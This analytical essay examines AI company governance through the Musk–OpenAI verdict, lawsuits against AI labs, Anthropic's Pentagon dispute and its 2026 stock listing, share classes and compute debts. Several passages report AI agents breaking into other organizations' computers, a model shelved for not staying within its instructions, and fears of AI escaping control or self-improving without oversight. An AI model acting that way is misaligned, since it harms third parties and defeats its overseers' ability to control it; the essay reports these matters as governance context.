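By August 2021 the public knew that OpenAI had investors, that it had capped their returns and that Microsoft had put in $1 billion. Microsoft's cap was still secret, and its $10 billion investment was more than a year away. A donor may therefore have to sue long before the largest changes happen. Suppose a charity admits investors in year one, and they first push it into a dangerous decision in year six. A donor who knew about the investors from the start, and had three years to sue over their admission, would have run out of time in year four. Whether the later decision would give the donor a new claim is a separate question.

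Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might struggle there. His company xAI had appealed to that court by the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets. For the charity case, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported only that he had promised to appeal.

### What the verdict left open

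The jury did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, whether its directors had to put the mission first, or whether Microsoft helped them do otherwise. It also did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire OpenAI employees for a rival.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said the verdict took "a worst-case scenario off the table" for investors. That is true of Musk's lawsuit, subject to an appeal. But a finding about what one donor knew does not decide whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made in 2025 to the attorneys general, who were not parties to the suit.

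Latsonas explains that donors usually can't sue to make a charity use their money as they expected, because supervision rests largely with attorneys general. Musk got further than that rule suggests. Former OpenAI employees supported part of his argument in a brief by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, urging the court to take the limits of the original nonprofit form seriously. Because there was no ruling on the merits, neither OpenAI nor the next person to make that argument will have a precedent to rely on.

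### The people who signed nothing

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. The groups were the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. They alleged that the companies had knowingly created technology that could cause a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

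The groups relied on California's unfair competition law, which doesn't require a contract with the company. They argued that the companies were endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including their computers. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports that the groups also said they had diverted resources from other work to deal with the harm. They presumably said this to show that they had suffered a loss themselves.

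The plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing and deploying certain advanced models, and from working on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. The case was still pending when Anthropic listed its shares later that month.

Even if every investor in the hypothetical company had signed a mission-primacy clause, these groups could still sue the company over the model with a 1% risk of a $2 trillion disaster. The clause would be no defense, because the investors could waive only their own rights. If the groups won, the investors would bear much of the cost.

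The companies' own warnings may even help the plaintiffs. Investors who buy shares after reading that AI could be catastrophic have accepted a risk, but people who own no shares can cite the same warning as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The complaint quotes executives for this purpose, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly.

The allegations are untested. The plaintiffs' evidence is strongest where AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, since those incidents had identifiable victims. They will find it harder to persuade a judge to stop five companies' research on the grounds that a future model might escape control. A judge could accept that the public never consented to the risk and still decide that lawmakers should set the limit.

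Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They asked for penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure that the models were aligned with human values.

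### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Lawsuits can force a company to give up profit, but Anthropic's managers did so by choice in the company's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The department demanded permission for "any lawful use" and threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk and use emergency powers to force the company to remove the restrictions.

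Dario Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he defended the restriction on mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and the restriction on fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable for them. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation.

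Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives gave the court sworn estimates of the damage. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists these estimates.

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives said |
|---|---|---|
| All 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Possible reduction |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
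| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million a year | Could shrink substantially or disappear |
| A partner's project for the US drug regulator | More than $100 million | Expected revenue gone |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One financial technology customer | $5 million | Contract cut in half |

Anthropic gave these estimates when it needed to convince a judge that it was suffering serious harm. Four days earlier, it had tried to reassure its customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both claims could be true if nervous customers left without being legally required to, but each served Anthropic's interests at the time.

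Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, as the reporter Andrew Moran noted when the company listed. The expected loss of $150 million is less than half a percent of that. A loss of $3 billion, one reading of "multiple billions", would equal about 9%. The company grew very quickly despite the dispute, though it might have grown faster without it.

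Given what Anthropic knew at the time, its refusal was a real financial risk. Amodei could not have known in February how small the losses might look by November. Ives, the Wedbush analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the designation was a "nightmare situation" and that business customers were putting projects on hold. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, warned the court that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive.

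### Good intentions in court

Anthropic won one of its two cases on 27 August, when a federal judge in California set aside a designation made under a law that applies only when an "adversary" engages in sabotage or subversion. The judge found that enforcing contract restrictions in good faith did not fit that description, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

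On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

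Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

A charter could not have changed the result in Washington. It can protect directors from stockholders who object to a costly restriction, but it can't protect the company from a customer powerful enough to punish it for that restriction.

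### Did the charter make a difference?

Neither of Amodei's two statements mentions the charter, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) identifies the company as a public benefit corporation in its list of parties, but its introduction attributes the refusal to the company's founding beliefs, its usage policy and its judgment that Claude was not reliable enough. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* summarizes Anthropic's position as a commitment to the public. That wording is close to the charter's, but it does not show that directors relied on the charter.

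The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that the structure did matter. In their account, Anthropic exists mainly to pursue safe AI, and its trust governs the company rather than collecting profits. OpenAI now earns money that its Foundation can spend on health and other causes. OpenAI's directors could therefore defend a military contract as a source of charitable funds, while Anthropic's directors would find it harder to argue that the same contract serves the mission.

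This is a useful account of the arguments available to each board, but it doesn't show that either board used them. The two companies also have different leaders, customers and reputations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of their charters. Goldblatt's analysis of the same dispute put more weight on the leaders' convictions. OpenAI's directors also cannot count charitable income in favor of a contract if the decision concerns safety and security, because their certificate requires them to consider only the mission in such decisions.

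Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. If a weapon killed the wrong people because Claude made a mistake, Anthropic could face lawsuits and its reputation could be ruined. If Anthropic dropped its restrictions under pressure, it might lose customers who pay for a careful supplier and employees who joined because of those restrictions. Directors of an ordinary corporation could have cited all of these reasons and relied on the business judgment rule.

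The charter could also have helped without anybody mentioning it, because a chief executive who knows that stockholders will find it hard to sue or replace the board may feel freer to turn down money. Eldar and Ørberg note that the failsafe seems to be reserved for extreme circumstances, and the dispute is consistent with that. But stockholders may have agreed with Amodei or expected the company to recover.

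Better evidence would be minutes or testimony in which directors said that, without the charter, they would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, or a vote in which the Trust's directors overruled managers who wanted to accept. Companies are also more likely to publicize decisions to give up money than decisions to choose profit, so even a long list of costly refusals could overstate how often they put the mission first.

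### Pauses in training

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

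OpenAI went further in September. According to Hindustan Times, its spokesman Drew Pusateri confirmed a pause in the training of its strongest models, which OpenAI would restart only with extra safeguards in place. At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

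| Decision | Known cost | Who made or announced it | Credit given to a governing document or body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Executives' estimates, up to billions | Amodei announced it | None in his statements |
| OpenAI pauses training | Unknown | OpenAI; a spokesman confirmed the September pause | None in his quoted statement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | OpenAI; the person or committee is unclear | None known |
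| Anthropic pauses riskier training | Unknown | Anthropic; the person or committee is unclear | None known |

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra itself. Managers may instead have made the decision, either on the committee's advice or before the committee learned of it. If the committee stopped the release over managers' objections, that would be direct evidence that the 2025 safeguards work.

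Investors may have wanted the pauses too. Suppose the invented company's release would bring in its $10 billion evenly over a year. A two-week delay would then cost at most about $385 million. If the company uses the time to reduce the risk of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, and a disaster would wipe out its $500 billion value, stockholders avoid an expected loss of $500 million. The delay therefore benefits them financially, even if they don't care about the public.

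Shelving a model is more expensive, but a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. Business customers would hesitate to give it access to their files, and the company that made it would have to worry about its own computers. In the invented example, investors prefer to wait once the risk exceeds 2%. A cautious decision is good evidence that the mission outranked profit only if the danger was high enough to threaten the public but low enough that investors wanted to proceed. Outsiders can't tell whether the danger from GPT-6.1 Astra was in that range.

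Government pressure may also explain the September pause, which Pusateri described after Florida had asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. A company that has already paused can tell the judge that no order is necessary. The pause could still be sincere, and OpenAI had security reasons of its own. But this incentive makes it hard to say what the mission contributed, especially since government pressure favored caution here and had worked against it in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

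### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models. The new version dropped a pledge, included in earlier versions, to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

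The cost of keeping the old pledge is unknown, but it could have been enormous because Anthropic would have had to keep paying for computing power during a pause. As with the training pauses, it is unclear which people or bodies inside Anthropic drove the change, and no known document attributes it to the charter or the Trust.

A serious argument for the new policy is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one releases an equally capable model a month later, the public gains a month and may face a greater risk afterwards. Amodei made a related case in September, when he called on the whole industry to slow down. According to Moran, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who believes this could sincerely think that a pause by one company does little good.

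The argument is also convenient, because it excuses a company from pausing when a pause would cost it the most. A company with a long lead can pause for a month and still have the best model on sale. A company with a rival close behind would lose much more, and under the new policy its commitment to stop no longer applies. Its managers also have to judge how large the lead is, and they have a financial reason to think it is small.

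Anthropic had the same charter when it dropped the pledge and when it turned down the Pentagon. The balancing duty allows both decisions, so neither is much evidence of what the charter requires. The August pause, six months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, weakens the argument that the pledge was essential, but the pause covered only part of the company's training and lasted several weeks. The pledge would have mattered most if safeguards had remained inadequate for a year while competitors kept going, and Anthropic's written policy now allows it to continue in that situation.

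## Anthropic's prospectus and stock-market listing, October to November 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, eight months after it dropped its pledge to pause. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential shareholders. Anthropic's earlier investors had mostly been venture funds and large companies that could negotiate terms and ask for documents. The company now had to tell the general public that its directors might turn down profits and that buyers would have almost no say over this.

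### What the prospectus warns buyers about

The risk factors take up nearly 100 pages of the prospectus. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik, Anthropic warns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop and deploy them responsibly. Anthropic says it tries to reduce these risks but cannot promise to succeed. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the prospectus also mentions new bioweapons and AI that evolves beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control".

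Anthropic also warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if this hurts stockholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. It says it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", its name for the public benefit in its charter. These warnings protect the company from complaints by stockholders who think it gave up too much profit, and by those who bought shares for the mission and think it gave up too little, because both groups were told of the risk.

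Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Hiltzik finds the effort to warn investors remarkable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. They are applying different standards. Few companies tell investors that their product might end humanity, but Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%, and the risk factor Hiltzik quotes doesn't suggest a risk anywhere near that high. It also links the danger to irresponsible development, so a reader who trusts Anthropic might conclude that the warning is mainly about other companies.

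### How the warnings compare with OpenAI's

In its prospectus, Anthropic asks buyers not to see their purchase "in purely transactional terms". This is a much milder version of OpenAI's advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because unlike a donor, someone who buys a share for partly idealistic reasons can still hope to get rich.

The two warnings differ more in legal effect. OpenAI's was part of a contract in which investors accepted that nobody owed them a profit. Anthropic's is a disclosure, which makes it harder for buyers to claim later that the company misled them but doesn't waive any of their rights. Anthropic's directors must still weigh stockholders' financial interests under the balancing duty, and the listing made it much easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors do this.

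| | OpenAI's warning, 2019 to 2023 | Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request to investors | Think of the money "in the spirit of a donation" | Do not think "in purely transactional terms" |
| Duty to make a profit | None | None as such, but directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests |
| Legal function | A contract that includes waivers | A disclosure of risks |
| Audience | Investors and employees who joined the agreements | Anyone who can buy a listed share |

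OpenAI's investors had lawyers and negotiated their return caps one by one. A person who buys Anthropic shares through a phone app a month after the listing signs nothing and may never open the prospectus, so she can hardly be said to have given informed consent to its terms. But Anthropic relies on her consent less than OpenAI relied on its investors' consent, because she hasn't waived a claim to profit. It relies instead on share classes that leave her almost no power over who runs the company.

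### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of the terms, and Mowshowitz and NDTV Profit describe the class for employees.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
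| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, from a single share | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters | None |

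Issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. The prospectus says Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, about 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, judging by Lichtenberg's report that the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company. The founders therefore own about 10% of the company, and four of them together own less than 6%. If all seven keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, four people with little more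 than 1% of the company could still decide most stockholder votes.

The pledge is one reason to trust them with that power, because it reduces their personal gain from a risky release, though it doesn't eliminate it. At $83 a share, Dario Amodei's stake is worth about $20 billion. If a new model raised the share price by 10%, he would gain about $400 million for himself and $1.6 billion to give away. Someone with plans for the $1.6 billion might want it as much as an ordinary investor would.

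If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder left and the other six split three to three over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes supported, 60% of the Class F votes would also support it and it would pass. Public stockholders and the founders would therefore decide the matter through their Class A shares.

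The structure also makes it harder for a buyer to take over the company and abandon its mission. A hostile buyer could acquire every publicly traded share and still lose a general stockholder vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, says Anthropic warned that its arrangements could obstruct an unwanted merger or tender offer.

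But the founders might drop the mission themselves. If the board proposed giving up Anthropic's public benefit status, four founders could supply the majority vote needed to approve the change, unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold.

### The seventh board seat

Most accounts say that the Trust elects a majority of the seven-seat board. This is formally correct, because four of the seats are for Class T directors, but the fourth Class T seat is different from the other three, as the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News explains.

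| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | The Trust |
| Three | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | In practice, the founders |
| One | The Trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent | The Trust, but only if the committee consents |

The Trust can appoint or remove three directors by itself, and the founders, who will probably control the nominating committee, can do the same with three others. Neither can appoint or remove a majority alone.

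This gives the Trust less power than it had before. Under the rules in place just before the listing, described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust could choose four directors without anyone's consent, although one of its seats was vacant in early October.

Suppose the invented company had Anthropic's new board when it had to decide whether to release its model with a 1% risk of a $2 trillion disaster. The Trust's three directors want to wait, the founders' three want to proceed, and the seventh sides with the founders. The trustees could not replace the seventh director in time unless the committee agreed. If she voted to wait, the founders could not remove her either, because they have no power to start the process. This unusual security might let her act independently. But someone with strong views on safety or commerce is unlikely to get the seat, since each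 side can reject the other's preferred candidate.

An empty seat might suit the founders better. Under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive could break a tie on the board. If that rule still applied after the listing, the committee could reject every nominee and give Amodei the deciding vote in any three-to-three split.

The founders' influence over the committee depends on the Trust's own power. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of its board, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that must approve the Trust's fourth director.

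Gadinis told the Associated Press that the Trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point. If the trustees disagree with managers, he said, they have to go to the effort of removing directors, "and they may not be able to remove a majority". Boards usually choose their own committees, so a Trust with four loyal directors might be able to take over the nominating committee, but it would first have to persuade the founders' committee to accept the fourth director.

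The Trust still has real power, because three directors can demand information, object formally and resign in public, any of which would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. The board has also set up a safety and risk committee of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, though neither made his career in AI safety. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They therefore depend on these directors to notice a problem and act on it.

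### Who can override the Trust now

Before the listing, outside investors had a substantial part in the failsafe, the power to overrule the Trust. Morley and colleagues had described it as a protection for stockholders' interests. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust by acting together. The employees vote on this through Class E stock, which gives them almost no vote on anything else.

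If founders and employees hold the power, outside investors have lost much of the protection that led Fried and Reiter to prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Those investors would have to persuade insiders to use the failsafe for them. But a hedge fund that wants faster releases can't buy enough Class A shares to threaten the trustees.

The change could help or harm the public, depending on what insiders want. It makes the Trust safer from Wall Street pressure, but it also lets founders and staff overrule the trustees who are supposed to check them. That matters most if founders and staff become too attached to winning the AI race. How easily they could overrule the trustees depends on how large a majority of Class E votes the rules require.

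Anthropic tried to give more voting power to employees who care about things other than money. According to Mowshowitz, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity. If an employee owned $8 million in shares and pledged half, a 10% rise in the price would still earn her $400,000, and her chosen charity would gain the same amount. The rule favors generous employees, but they may not be cautious.

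Class E also gives Anthropic's employees an orderly way to oppose the Trust, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they opposed their board in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could still threaten to leave if they lost the vote.

Nobody outside the company can check all of this. In the pre-listing version of the certificate, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that this power must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

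### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' control is not permanent. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Hiltzik says that the arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three remain at the company. Both could be right if founders may stay in the LLC for a time after leaving the company. In that case, a founder who had joined a competitor might still be helping to choose Anthropic's directors.

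Class E expires at the same time as Class F. Class A holders would then elect the three stockholder directors, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company. The Trust still looks to him like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. It is unclear who could use the failsafe after Classes E and F, which now hold it, expire.

The board would then split into three groups, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile buyers, who had to win elections in at least two years to replace a majority. Staggered terms might also slow the Trust if it wanted to change direction, unless it kept the power to remove its directors mid-term.

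According to The Standard, Anthropic's directors would have to keep following the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This offers some protection, but those provisions let directors balance the mission against profit, and the new holder could pick directors who gave profit more weight.

### Bills that come due whatever the mission requires

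A mission clause does not cancel a company's debts to its suppliers, although stockholders can lose their votes and may never receive profits. Anthropic's early November amendment to its prospectus listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, payable through 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reported that $69.8 billion of this was due in the 12 months after 30 September. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

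| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion |
| Raised in the November share sale | $81.3 billion |

Some of these suppliers are also stockholders. Google and Amazon own Class N shares, which give them no vote on who runs Anthropic, but its directors still have to find the money it has promised them. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

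### Could Anthropic afford to pause?

For now, Anthropic could delay a model and still meet its commitments. Its June cash and the proceeds of the share sale total $213 billion. Even if it earned nothing for a year, which is far worse than the likely effect of delaying one model, it would have about $142 billion left after paying the first year's $70.7 billion, before wages, taxes and other costs. The commitments are therefore a weak reason to release a dangerous model in 2027.

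Selling stock made it easier for the company to be cautious, because stockholders, unlike lenders, cannot demand their money back. These buyers also have no votes, which makes them close to ideal investors for a company that might have to stop. The $81.3 billion covers more than a year of the company's obligations.

Waiting will become more expensive for Anthropic. If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments, the company will have to pay about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Anthropic has in effect promised its suppliers that it will grow, and without that growth it would find a long pause in 2029 much harder to survive.

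The known terms give Anthropic little flexibility. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Payments begin only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data center would postpone them, but leaving a finished one idle would not. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or about 24%, is subject to conditions or termination rights. Some of those rights may let Anthropic cancel an order, but others may belong to the suppliers. No known term would excuse Anthropic from paying if it found that a model was dangerous.

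One agreement could make a pause more costly. Anthropic may pay for some of its leases by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chip company Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying Fortune, says the notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price.

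The higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest on $10 billion of notes. If the notes converted, Broadcom would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion for $10 billion of debt, and the other stockholders would bear the difference. A board's decision to withdraw a popular model could trigger these terms as easily as the loss of customers to a rival.

In a separate $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion. If a pause in sales threatened those payments, Broadcom would have a strong reason to press Anthropic to resume selling.

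An AI lab can more easily afford to pause training than to pause sales. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more capacity than the company could offer, so if it stopped training a risky model, it could sell some of that computing power through its existing products and perhaps raise its revenue for a while.

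A long pause would hurt Anthropic later, once competitors had better models. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for Anthropic and attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. The five largest customers supply about a quarter of revenue, and many customers have no long-term contract. Customers could leave quickly during a pause, while Anthropic would still have to pay for computing.

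### Amodei's pledge and the business plan

On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release, but the prospectus makes that promise look harder to keep. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz also finds that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its proposals for slowing down to apply to the whole industry.

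Amodei could hold both positions by delaying a particular model until it passes its tests while refusing to slow the company's general progress as long as competitors carry on. But the pledge would then protect the public only from dangers that the tests detect in time. It would offer little to someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of the whole race.

Kreps worries that competition will erode such commitments. She told the Associated Press that Chinese models may answer almost any question, including dangerous ones, and wondered whether American companies would rethink their guardrails. The founders' voting power can stop stockholders from punishing a cautious chief executive, but it can't stop customers from switching to competitors or the chief executive from deciding that caution loses too much business.

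Gadinis is more hopeful about publicity. He thinks the extra disclosure and questions that a listed company faces could do as much to keep Anthropic honest as its special structure. He has a point, particularly about money, because investors can now see what Anthropic owes and when, which outsiders could only guess at a year earlier. But securities law mainly requires companies to disclose facts that matter to investors, so a safety test could worry the public without Anthropic having to include it in a quarterly report.

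### What strong demand does not show

CBS News reported that Anthropic's share price jumped on the first day of trading. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which corresponds to about 980 million shares, or close to 6% of the company. CBS News called the sale a record, although Hiltzik puts SpaceX's sale in June at about $86 billion. Hiltzik's figure may include extra shares sold after the initial offering, which would explain the discrepancy.

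People who bought the shares may still have believed the warnings, because even an investor who fully believed that AI might kill everyone would have little reason to avoid the shares. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's bonds, which would be worth no more or less than its stock if everyone were dead.

Suppose an investor with $100 chooses between Anthropic shares and a government bond. The shares will be worth $120 and the bond $105 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case neither will be worth anything to her. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the shares have an expected value of $118.80 and the bond $103.95. At a 25% risk, the figures are $90 and $78.75. The shares are the better purchase in both cases, so nobody can infer from her buying them how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

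In a smaller disaster, such as an accident that bankrupted Anthropic but left the rest of the economy intact, the shares would lose their value while the bond kept its own. A high share price is therefore some evidence that investors don't expect lawsuits to ruin the company.

The price also doesn't show whether buyers took the warning about lost profits seriously. They may have believed it and thought the shares were cheap enough anyway, or expected Anthropic to give up profit so rarely that it hardly mattered. Their acceptance of weak voting rights is even less informative, because accepting them has become routine. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about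 19 percentage points over their first three years. An investor could accept Anthropic's terms purely because shares with similar terms have performed well before.

A better test will come when Anthropic announces an expensive decision and cites safety as the reason. If the share price hardly moves, investors probably expected such a decision or think it will pay off in the long run. If the price falls sharply, many of them probably hadn't taken the warning seriously. Either way, investors would struggle to force the company to reverse the decision, though employees paid in shares might object.

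### OpenAI waits

OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman then said it would not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI will have to explain in its prospectus that directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, a stricter rule than any of Anthropic's.

In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if this structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's listing makes such a request harder to justify, since investors paid $81.3 billion for shares that gave them almost no control over a company with a mission. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic's directors may still consider profit when deciding whether to release a model.
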